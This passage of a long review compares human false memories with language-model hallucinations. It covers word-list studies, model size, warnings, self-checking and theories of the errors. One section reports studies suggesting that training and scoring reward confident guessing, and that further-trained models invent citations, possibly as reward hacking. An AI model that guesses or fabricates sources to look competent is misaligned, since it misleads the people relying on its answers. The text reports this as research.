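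Brainerd and Reyna tested their explanation in *Explaining Developmental Reversals in False Memory* by giving word lists to children aged 6, 10 and 14. False memory for missing words rose with age when the words on a list were related, but fell with age for the same missing words when the list was unrelated. Older children were therefore not just more willing to accept those particular words. The 2008 review concludes that learning to connect meanings is both necessary and sufficient for the increase. But an association theory can also explain this result, because activation doesn't converge on the missing word when the list is unrelated.

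Telling children the theme should separate the theories better. If young children miss the gist, naming it should increase their false memories more than it increases older children's. Howe and colleagues describe three earlier experiments with conflicting results:

- Telling children that the words would have similar meanings increased false memories more in 6- and 11-year-olds than in 14-year-olds.
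- Naming the theme increased false recall by similar amounts from age 7 to 13.
- Naming the category made no difference to false recall from age 5 to 11.

In Howe and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants heard a label before each list, such as "fruit" or "medical things". Labels raised false recall from 26% to 35% for category lists but only from 26% to 27% for DRM lists, and they didn't affect younger children more. Howe and colleagues argue that the labels acted as extra associates. "Fruit" may bring a particular fruit directly to mind, and the category labels were more strongly linked to their lures than the DRM labels were (0.34 against 0.13).

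In the second experiment, where the two kinds of label were more evenly matched, labels had no effect. This doesn't fit the association theory perfectly either, because the category labels still had an average link of 0.25 to their lures and should have increased false recall at least a little.

Howe and colleagues found clearer evidence by changing the lists. They removed the strongest associate of the lure from some lists, and several weaker associates with the same combined strength from others. False recall fell from 44% to 21% in both cases. Removing one word should leave the theme of a list nearly intact, so a gist theory doesn't easily explain why errors roughly halved. A supporter of gist theory could reply that the strongest associate often conveys the theme best. The association theory predicts a fall, but a smaller one, since the missing words accounted for only 24% of the lists'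 backward strength.

In a third experiment, the researchers varied associative strength and closeness of meaning independently. Associative strength affected false recall and closeness of meaning affected correct recall, regardless of the children's age. This conflicts with Brainerd's results from 120 short lists, where shared meaning predicted errors at every level of association. Brainerd's experiments used recognition tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

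Howe and colleagues also cite evidence that lures come to mind less automatically in children. In a 2005 experiment, Howe told some children to forget one list before they studied another. These children later produced fewer lures than children who were not told to forget. If the lures had come to mind automatically, as they seem to in adults, the children should have found them very hard to suppress.

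Another possible explanation is that the lists suit adults better, because researchers usually choose them from associations collected from adults. However, *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which the age pattern remained even when the material suited children's knowledge.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Howe (2008) argued in *What is false memory development the development of?* that association explains the age trend as well as gist does and also predicts some further results. The experiments with altered lists support him, but mainly for recall.

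### Knowledge without a difference in age

Children differ from adults in many ways besides knowledge, but researchers can separate knowledge from age by testing the same people in two languages. Suarez and Beato (2021), in *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory*, reviewed eight articles and concluded that people falsely recognise more lures in the language they know better.

In one experiment, English speakers with no formal instruction in Spanish accepted 68% of lures in English and 16% in Spanish. Not understanding the Spanish words may explain some of that gap. But native Spanish speakers who mainly used English in daily life also accepted more lures in English (70%) than in Spanish (52%). The difference depended on which language they used more, not which they had learned first. Both theories can explain this, since people probably extract themes and activate associates more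 easily in a familiar language.

Knowledge can also reverse the usual age trend for misinformation. Otgaar and colleagues found 29 articles on children in the standard misinformation procedure, and most reported that susceptibility to false details fell with age. They then made a film of a robbery that included things people associate with a pistol, such as a perpetrator in a black jacket, but no pistol. In experiments with films of this kind, older children and adults accepted false suggestions about missing details more often than younger children. Adults seem to be more vulnerable when the false detail fits what they know about such events.

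### What size does to a model's errors

Larger language models, meaning those with more weights (parameters), generally know more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of size in the BLOOM family of models, so each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Knowing more facts should reduce errors that come from ignorance. But a model also has to learn to associate Obama with Chicago before that association can lead it to give the wrong birthplace.

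TruthfulQA, an early test released in 2021 by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, which seemed to show that size made the problem worse.

Later models didn't follow this pattern. In Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, the version with 70 billion parameters gave truthful and informative answers to about half the questions, compared with about a third for the version with 7 billion. OpenAI reported in the same year that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, but much better after it. TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of association, because a model that repeats the claim about knuckles may have been trained on many copies of it, whereas a model can call Kim Jong Un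 a singer even if that claim appears nowhere in its training data.

Experiments on overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one, test association more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on artificial statements and found that the relative rate of overshadowing rose with the logarithm of model size. They suggest that larger models compress information more and so lose some of the detail that distinguishes a rare fact. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported more of these errors in larger models, but its five models came from different families. The later study included five sizes from one family, Pythia, which makes it more likely that size itself caused the increase.

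*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found that, among models trained on the same data, larger ones that trained for longer tended to hallucinate less. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is probably compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because they designed their data so that each rare fact had a common competitor with similar wording, while many facts in an ordinary database have none.

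Adding more facts to the training data raised the hallucination rate, and models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to their lowest rate. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so a comparison between a small and a large commercial model mixes the effect of model size with the opposing effect of more data.

De Langis and colleagues found that larger models accepted fewer lures than smaller ones when the word lists were in the prompt. People, by contrast, accept more lures as they grow from children into adults.

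### Three ways to count errors

Claims that larger models make "more" or "worse" errors may refer to any of three quantities:

- Errors per question are wrong answers divided by all questions.
- Errors per question not answered correctly are wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals. This is how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one.
- Plausibility per error is the share of wrong answers that seem right by some test, such as whether a reader who doesn't know the answer accepts them.

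In this invented example, a small and a large model each receive 100 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 42 | 24 |
| Refusals | 28 | 6 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 21 | 18 |
| Errors per question | 42% | 24% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Plausibility per error | 50% | 75% |

The large model is better in most respects. It gives 43% fewer wrong answers, but only 14% fewer plausible ones. If readers catch every implausible error and miss every plausible one, the errors they miss also fall by only 14%. Readers who have learned to trust the large model may also check it less.

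Real models can show part of this pattern. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reports their results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the PersonQA figures are shares of all questions.

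| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| | o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% |

o3 made fewer errors per question than the smaller o4-mini. When it didn't give the right answer, it was slightly more likely to give a false one, but that difference is small enough to be chance. The gaps between models with different training are much larger. On SimpleQA, the two small models gave about the same number of right answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones because it almost never declined to answer. How often a model declines seems to depend more on training than on size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models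 of 2026.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024). Early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more training to follow instructions were more likely to give a wrong answer that looked sensible. People who checked the answers often missed errors on difficult questions.

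This doesn't show that size made the models more prone to association, because size and training changed together in many of the comparisons. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot because, once a model can answer the easy questions, a larger share of its errors will be on hard ones, where readers are less likely to know the answer.

The closest match to a developmental reversal comes from comparing topics within one model. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-3-8B made fewer errors about well-known people than about obscure ones, but it produced more associated hallucinations about the well-known people. Bilingual people similarly accept more lures in the language they know better.

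To test whether size has this effect too, researchers could ask the same questions of several sizes of one model family trained on the same data. It would be a reversal only if larger models produced more associated hallucinations per question. If these hallucinations only became a larger share of a shrinking number of errors, larger models would be making fewer mistakes of every kind, whereas adults recalled more lures than children did.

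## Attempts to prevent the errors in people and models

People can avoid falsely remembering "sleep" by storing better memories of the words they did hear, by requiring stronger evidence before they answer "old", or by recalling something that rules "sleep" out. *Escape from illusion*, a review of ways to reduce false memories, groups them by whether they act when people study the material, when they try to remember it, or both. This matters because people who simply require stronger evidence will reject some true memories along with the false ones, a loss that better evidence may prevent.

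Timing also limits how much a warning in a prompt can help a language model. The model learned to associate Obama with Chicago during training, which is its equivalent of study, so the warning always comes afterward.

### Warnings about word lists

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the illusion before they hear the lists. *Remembering words not presented in lists* (Gallo, Roberts and Seamon, 1997) compared three groups. The first knew nothing about the illusion, the second was told to avoid all false alarms, and the third was warned specifically about critical lures. The third group accepted fewer lures than either of the others. Since the second group had also been urged to be cautious, general caution doesn't explain the whole benefit of the warning.

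The forewarned group still accepted many lures. They also divided their "old" responses between "remember" and "know" in similar proportions for lures and studied words, so the false memories that occurred despite the warning didn't seem to feel weaker than memories of studied words. McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, also found that false recognition persisted despite explicit warnings and a test immediately after study. Kimball and Bjork (2002) note that it has appeared even when experimenters both warned people and trained them with the lists.

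A forewarned person knows that a related word will be missing but has to work out which one. If they realise while memorising the list that the word is "sleep", they can note its absence and reject it later. This identify-to-reject strategy, described by Cadavid and colleagues, works best for lists with an obvious theme. The person must search for the missing word while memorising a new word every second or two, and then remember at the test what they noticed.

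Warnings given after study reduce false memories less than warnings given before it, because people can no longer check for a missing word while they hear the list. They have to reconstruct the theme from memory and decide whether "sleep" seems familiar because they heard it. If they rejected every word that fits a theme, they would also reject many words that were on the lists.

Using a warning may also take time, since looking for a reason to reject a word probably takes longer than judging whether it feels familiar. In one experiment, forewarned people accepted fewer lures than uninformed people when both groups had up to eight seconds to judge each word.

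Feedback during the test seems to help less than a warning. When experimenters told people after each answer whether it was right, people could adjust how readily they called a word "old", but they got no better at telling old words from new ones and accepted no fewer lures.

### Warnings about misleading information

Warnings after the event seem more useful when the false detail came from someone else. In 2014, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay combined the results of experiments in which people learned, after receiving misinformation, that some of it was false. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect by more than half.

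Evidence suggests that a false detail often coexists with the true one, so a warned person may still be able to retrieve the stop sign and may remember reading about the yield sign in a questionnaire. A person who falsely remembers "sleep" from a word list has no such source to discount. Even with misinformation, a warning helps only if people can tell the sources apart. Lindsay's warned participants still reported many false details when the account was hard to distinguish from the event.

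### Expecting to remember a picture

In *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*, Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) tried to give people a better reason to reject lures. Participants heard 14 lists of 12 words and, with each word, saw either a line drawing of the object or the printed word. In the first experiment, each person saw only drawings or only print. In the second, each person saw drawings with half of the lists and print with the other half.

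| Participants | Lists studied with | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, one format | Print | 79% | 66% | 21% |
| | Drawings | 78% | 35% | 9% |
| Older, one format | Print | 72% | 72% | 18% |
| | Drawings | 71% | 46% | 11% |
| Younger, both formats | Print | 75% | 49% | 17% |
| | Drawings | 83% | 47% | 17% |
| Older, both formats | Print | 60% | 66% | 22% |
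| | Drawings | 77% | 63% | 22% |

When every word came with a drawing, younger adults accepted about half as many lures, and older adults about a third fewer. Schacter and colleagues attribute this to a distinctiveness heuristic, a rule of thumb that people apply at the test. Someone who has seen a drawing with every word expects to remember one, so if they hear "bread" and can't remember a drawing of it, they conclude that the word is new.

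The paper describes an earlier experiment by Strack and Bless that used the same logic. People studied pictures that were mostly of tools, with a few other objects that stood out. They later mistook about 25% to 30% of new tools for ones they had studied, but they never made this mistake with a new object of another kind, presumably because they were sure they would have remembered it.

The second experiment tested the explanation by showing each person both formats, which made the rule useless. People who didn't remember a drawing of "bread" couldn't conclude that the word was new, because it might have come from a printed list. They then accepted lures about equally often from both kinds of list.

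This result also counts against the idea that drawings work only by weakening people's memory of the theme. If they did, lures from the illustrated lists should have been less tempting in the second experiment too. With 24 people in each age group, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the 31-point difference in the first experiment.

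Other tasks do seem to change what people store. In *Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition* (Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey, 2024), students rated how pleasant each word was, which should draw attention to the individual word. The ordinary five-point rating improved recognition of studied words but didn't reduce false recognition. In a second experiment with fewer lists, students who also thought of one reason for each rating accepted fewer lures than students who only read the words.

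Alvarez-Martinez and colleagues cite Mark Huff and others, who used signal-detection analyses of similar tasks and found that people had both stored less information favouring the lures and applied a stricter standard at the test. Both explanations can therefore be right, though how far each applies depends on the task.

### Recalling enough to rule a word out

A person can also reject a lure by recalling the words that were on the list, a strategy called recall-to-reject. If a list had only three words and the person remembers all three, any other word must be new. Cadavid and colleagues cite work by David Gallo in which false recognition was extremely low for lists this short. The strategy depends on mutual exclusivity, meaning that what the person recalls must rule out the lure.

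Long lists make it nearly impossible to rule out a word by recalling the whole list. In the first 1995 experiment, students recalled 65% of the words from 12-word lists. If they had recalled each word independently with that probability, they would have recalled a whole list about once in 176 attempts (0.65¹² = 0.0057). They would also have needed to know that they had finished, since recalling "bed", "rest" and "tired" does not rule out "sleep" if other words might be missing.

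The strategy is much better suited to questions with a single right answer. Someone who recalls that Obama was born in Honolulu can reject Chicago without remembering anything else about him. A language model could in principle do the same if it can retrieve "Honolulu" when "Chicago" is in its context.

### Asking a model to reconsider

The closest equivalent of a warning for a model is an instruction to be careful. Simhi and colleagues urged models to be accurate and found that such instructions leave many errors in place. Letting a model say "I don't know", as Kim and colleagues did, mainly changes whether it answers.

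A general challenge to a model's answer can make its performance worse. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models did worse after being asked whether they were sure and told to think again. In another study it cites, models improved slightly when told to keep an answer only if they were very confident in it.

Kumaran and colleagues studied checking an answer separately from changing it. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, first answered 7,227 questions from TriviaQA without explaining its reasoning. It then received each question again with its own answer, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

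The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones (d′ = 1.67, c = −1.34). It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. This gain and the paper's significance test imply that roughly 300 wrong answers became right and roughly 40 right answers became wrong.

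A model can reject an answer it has just produced, although a check that only reused the original token probabilities would tend to favour that answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare producing an answer to recall, and checking it to recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested name is wrong, and a model may similarly use a different process to judge an answer than it used to produce it.

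Their data give this idea some support. Among wrong answers, the confidence the model had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probability didn't (0.48). The researchers also disrupted the model's representation of the answer, which reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on 1,000 questions. Restoring normal activity at the line-break token after the answer brought d′ back to 0.89. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, so the answer's own tokens probably carry similar information.

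However, a probe on this activity correlated much more strongly with the strength of the model's later verdict (0.91) than with whether the answer was right (0.46). Lu found the same kind of gap between truth and a model's own judgement. When a model checks its answer, it can use information that it didn't use the first time, but it can still approve a false answer for the same reason it gave that answer.

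### Plausible and implausible wrong answers

To measure how plausibility affects checking, Kumaran and colleagues chose 1,929 of the questions and had another model, GPT-4o, write three wrong answers, or foils, for each. A hard foil was close in meaning to the right answer and in the same category. An easy foil was on the same topic but clearly wrong, and an unrelated foil came from a different field. Gemma judged each foil, presented as "the candidate's answer", and then gave its own answer.

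| Wrong answer to check | Accepted as correct | d′ | c | Changed | Changed to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 | – | – |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 | 75% | 62–67% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 | 93% | 77–83% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 | 99% | 82–88% |

The last column is an estimate of the share of all foils that Gemma corrected, based on the share it changed and the paper's finding that 83% to 89% of changes were successful across the three types.

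Gemma accepted hard foils about 15 times as often as unrelated ones. A check that works very well on random wrong answers can therefore miss nearly a third of the plausible ones. Similarly, people's confidence ratings helped identify errors on weakly related words but not on critical lures.

Gemma may not have changed its standard, even though the criterion, c, moves a long way towards neutral in the table. It approved at least 97% of right answers in every condition. As in the invented example with related and unrelated words, c can change just because the wrong answers have moved further from the right ones.

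The acceptance rates are a safer guide than the values of d′, which depend heavily on small differences when rates are close to 0% or 100%. Kumaran and colleagues also don't explain which correct answers they used to calculate the hit rates for the foils. Their figures for unrelated foils don't quite agree, since a d′ of 5.08 and a c of −0.14 would imply that Gemma accepted about 0.8% of them, not 2%.

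Gemma was worst at rejecting its own errors, but a bias towards its own answers is only one possible reason. Those errors came from questions it had just answered wrongly, while the foils came from all 1,929 questions, most of which Gemma could answer. It could often reject a foil by retrieving the right answer, which is recall-to-reject under ideal conditions. Labelling Gemma's own errors as "the candidate's answer" in one group of prompts would test whether ownership matters.

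The hard foils are also only a rough match for associative errors. GPT-4o chose them for their plausibility, and nobody measured how strongly Gemma associated each one with the person or thing in the question. "Chicago" might be harder for Gemma to reject than another American city with no strong link to Obama.

### Evidence from outside the model

A developer could ask a model to give its evidence before it answers, much as the distinctiveness heuristic leads people to check whether they remember a drawing. But the association behind a wrong answer can also supply the evidence. A model inclined to say that Obama was born in Chicago could truthfully mention that he lived and worked there. Asking for a passage that states his birthplace is stricter, but someone has to check that the passage exists.

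Using a separate model to check the answer helps to the extent that the two models make different errors. If both have learned from text in which Obama and Chicago often appear together, the second may fail to catch the first one's mistake.

Supplying a document can add information that neither model has. In Wu and Xiao's test, giving GPT-6 Astra an explanation of the invented vocabulary cut its error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%. That is close to a best case for retrieval, because the researchers chose the explanation instead of relying on a search program to find it.

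In ordinary use, a program that searches by similarity of meaning could return a passage about a closely related person or term, unless it also checks for an exact match. The model also has to use what the program finds, and GPT-4.1's errors on recombined pairs of names show that a model can fail to do this even when the material is in its prompt.

### What the remedies cost in correct answers

The experiment with drawings shows that better evidence can reduce false alarms with little loss of hits. Among younger adults, drawings reduced false alarms to lures from 66% to 35%, while the hit rate was 78% with drawings and 79% without them. If they had achieved the same reduction only by raising their cut-off, their hit rate would have fallen to 50%. This calculation assumes a single scale of familiarity with equal variances, on which the cut-off would have had to rise by about 0.8 standard deviations.

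Their standard probably rose. Acceptance of lures from lists they hadn't studied fell from 28% to 8%, while critical lures stood out from comparable new words about equally in both groups (d′ of about 1.0). Most studied words still met the stricter standard because people could remember the drawings that went with them. Among older adults, the critical-lure d′ fell from about 1.5 to 0.9, so drawings may also have weakened the theme's effect on them.

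The benefit depended on the cue given in the test. When the test gave only the spoken word, people who had studied drawings recognised fewer of the studied words than people who had studied print (71% against 77% for younger adults, and 62% against 72% for older adults).

If the check had been used to withhold Gemma's answers on TriviaQA, then out of every 100 answers it would have withheld about 8 of the 24 or 25 wrong ones and 1 or 2 of the right ones. Accuracy would have risen from 75.5% to about 82% among the remaining answers. To be as useful, a cut-off on the model's original probabilities would have to withhold as many wrong answers while losing as few right ones. The results for associated hallucinations suggest that it often couldn't do this for those errors.

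With the same check, Gemma rejected a much larger share of its right answers on another task, in which it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When the right answer was "neither", Gemma rejected about 66% of its wrong answers but also 45% of its right ones. Refusal training can also make a model withhold right answers. One of Cheang and colleagues' retrained models refused nearly 30% of the new questions that the original model had answered correctly.

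## Arguments against treating the errors as the same

A person who falsely remembers "sleep" from a word list is wrong about an event in their own past, which psychologists class as an error of episodic memory. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is wrong about general knowledge, which in people is called semantic memory. A theory of how people judge past events may explain little about a model whose weights hold no record of such events.

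One reply is that people and models both make the error of answering a narrow question with a true association. "Sleep" is related to the words on the list, and Obama did live in Chicago. The similarity is real, but a model can't check its answer by trying to recall a speaker's voice, as a person can with the list. At best, it can retrieve the competing fact that Obama was born in Honolulu. People's errors of general knowledge may therefore be a better comparison.

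### Human errors of general knowledge

The ark question that names Moses instead of Noah comes from experiments Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes how they warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Across four such questions, people still answered as if the question were undistorted 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts. In a second study, people judged statements as true or false, and the wrong name came at the start of the sentence. The error rate fell to 26.5%, but both the format and the name's position had changed, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

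*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* attributes this Moses illusion to a shortcut in which people settle for a "good enough" interpretation of a sentence and don't check every word. The answer "Musk" to the question about a photo artist called Elon looks similar, but in the Moses question the experimenter supplies the false name, and "two" would be the right answer about Noah. People fail to notice a mismatch, whereas a model that answers "Chicago" supplies the false fact itself.

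In experiments from 2003 onwards, Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues had people read short stories that contained some false statements about the world, then take a general-knowledge test. The readers gave some of the false statements as answers, and often believed they had known them before reading the stories. Language models also learn from text without keeping a reliable record of which text a fact came from. However, the stories stated the wrong answers outright, as in a misinformation experiment, while a model could answer that Obama was born in Chicago even if no text ever said so.

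Clinical confabulation fits less well. Some patients with brain damage make false statements about their past or current situation without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues use the term for model errors that rewording doesn't correct, which they hypothesize occur because the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. Yet methods that gave models outside information corrected only about 20% of these errors, perhaps because the information often didn't include the missing fact. The patients' statements are also mostly about their own lives, which raises the problem of episodic memory again, and they result from brain damage, whereas models make their errors in normal operation.

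A closer human match to a model's hallucination would be someone naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The question tests general knowledge, and the wrong answer is a city the person strongly associates with the country. Researchers could ask people and models questions like this and compare their confidence. But most detailed theories of human false memory come from experiments on lists and events, so they might not apply even to this human error.

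### Fluent text and vivid memories

"Vivid" describes what a person reports experiencing. A model's text can be just as definite when the model has almost no information to base it on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

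Each of those answers was fluent, in the sense that it read well, but that doesn't show that the model assigned it a high probability. If the model had given one date a 90% chance, three attempts would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time. Recollective detail, such as the sound of a speaker's voice, differs from both fluency and probability because it concerns the original occasion. A model can generate detailed text without any such occasion. When asked about Kalai's dissertation, DeepSeek gave the wrong title, university and year.

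The best reply is to drop vividness and compare what researchers can measure in both people and models. Psychologists sometimes use "fluency" to mean the ease with which a word like "sleep" comes to mind. Its nearest counterpart in a model is a high probability for the associated answer. The comparison then covers confidence but not experience.

Comparing the two kinds of error also requires researchers to separate confident errors from hesitant ones. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Many published hallucination rates are therefore unsuitable for comparison with confident false memories.

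### Too few examples

A model might also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to association. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce errors even if every statement in that text were true.

Their argument compares producing true statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The statements to sort are half valid and half randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

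error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of statements above the cut-off under the model and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose the model gives many true statements too little probability, so they fall below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model must still put about the right total probability below the cut-off. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can take up very little of that total, and the rest goes to false statements. False statements above the cut-off add to the error rate directly.

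A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the sorting error is 10%, the model gives a wrong date at least (19.5% − δ) of the time.

When facts follow no pattern, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once gives a rough lower limit on the error rate. If many facts appear only once, that suggests many others never appeared at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to account for the limited number of examples, N. This lowers the limit to about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million, again before subtracting δ.

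### A reward for guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and abstaining would be better. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used plain right-or-wrong grading.

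A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it gave no final answer. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting two of the published scores.

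| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would still reject the check. The experiment shows how scoring can discourage a remedy, but not that scoring caused the errors.

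Testing whether incentives cause hallucination requires changing the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. Incentives can therefore change how often a model gives a false answer, but this result doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in commercial models they cause.

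Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models with only pretraining and 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained-only ones. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, further training did not have its greatest effect where the incentive to invent citations was strongest. Naboulsi concluded that a reward for looking well sourced is a possible but unproven cause, since a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request.

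### Errors built into the model

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation based on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, learns which tokens occur together and nothing about whether statements are true. It places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because texts mention them together. Where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with something that fits the patterns it has learned. On their view, it can't detect when it lacks information, and "I don't know" is just another sequence of tokens it has learned to produce in certain contexts.

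Their evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. This result is useful to engineers, but it is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because a filter that passes only confirmed answers would work equally well whether the errors came from the model's structure, its training or chance.

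The claim that a transformer can't detect missing knowledge also conflicts with evidence that features for unfamiliar names influence whether a model refuses to answer. These features don't always track what the model doesn't know, but they allow an answer of "I don't know" to depend on more than the wording of the question.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues' proof applies to any model design, so they too expect errors after pretraining. They also point out that a program with a database of answers could avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know" to everything else, which is close to how the Licensing Oracle works. The two sides disagree about whether the language model itself can learn when to abstain. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web summary of the Kalai paper, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain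 when uncertain.

### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Where errors should be most common | Which wrong answer to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Facts that the training text states once or never | Any answer of the right type, often a different one each time |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Questions on which the model is unsure | No particular answer |
| Structure of the model | Topics with little training text | One that continues a familiar pattern |
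| Association | Facts with a stronger competitor | The competitor, repeatedly |

The three wrong birthdays fit the first row well. Associated hallucinations fit the last row better, since they were more common about famous people than about obscure ones. That evidence isn't decisive, because the identity of a famous person's father may still be an obscure fact.

A better test would vary how often the competing answer appears in the training text while keeping the number of statements of the right answer fixed. If errors increased, a shortage of examples couldn't be the reason. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing come close, because they controlled how often common and rare facts appeared. Kalai and colleagues leave out such competition in their calculation for one-off facts, since they assume that the answers to different questions are unrelated. But their result is a minimum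 error rate, so association could add further errors.

Incentives and association can also work together, much as they do in a recognition test. A reward for guessing resembles a lax criterion, while association makes particular words more familiar. Scoring could explain why a model answers when it should abstain, and association could explain why it answers "Chicago" instead of "Denver". The association account is best defended by limiting it to the choice of wrong answer.

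### What a shared mechanism would mean

Even if association affects both kinds of error, people and models might produce them in different ways. For example, someone can work out 12 × 15 by long multiplication or by adding up fifteen twelves and get 180 either way. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that calculates: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries it out.

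In *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, Barros (2025) defends the analogy mainly by comparing the problems that brains and language models face. Barros argues that both use prediction to fill gaps in incomplete information, so both sometimes fill them wrongly. The comparison is plausible but theoretical, with no new experiments, and it covers visual illusions and psychosis as well as false memories. It is too broad to explain why people falsely remember "sleep" and not "pillow". The problems also differ in detail, because people taking a recognition test judge whether a word occurred, while a model in pretraining predicts the next token.

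At the level of procedure, a shared mechanism would mean that people and language models both add up support from many associates and respond to the total. The theorem from Ray Barman and colleagues is a claim of this kind. Experiments that remove part of a model's memory, or block information from a person's name, support the comparison for the process that makes a wrong answer available, but not for a check on where the answer came from. Unaltered models also usually reject lures when the list is in the prompt.

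The analogy doesn't require a shared mechanism at the level of hardware, which would mean that neurons and computer chips carry out the procedure in the same physical way.

### Stored memories that merge

Associative memory networks offer a possible procedure that could apply to both brains and models. A network of this kind stores each memory as a point in space. It assigns an energy to every possible state, and from any starting state it moves downhill until it reaches a minimum, which is the memory it retrieves. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, analyse when such a network settles on something that nobody stored. A common energy function is

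E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−(β/2)‖x − m_i‖²)

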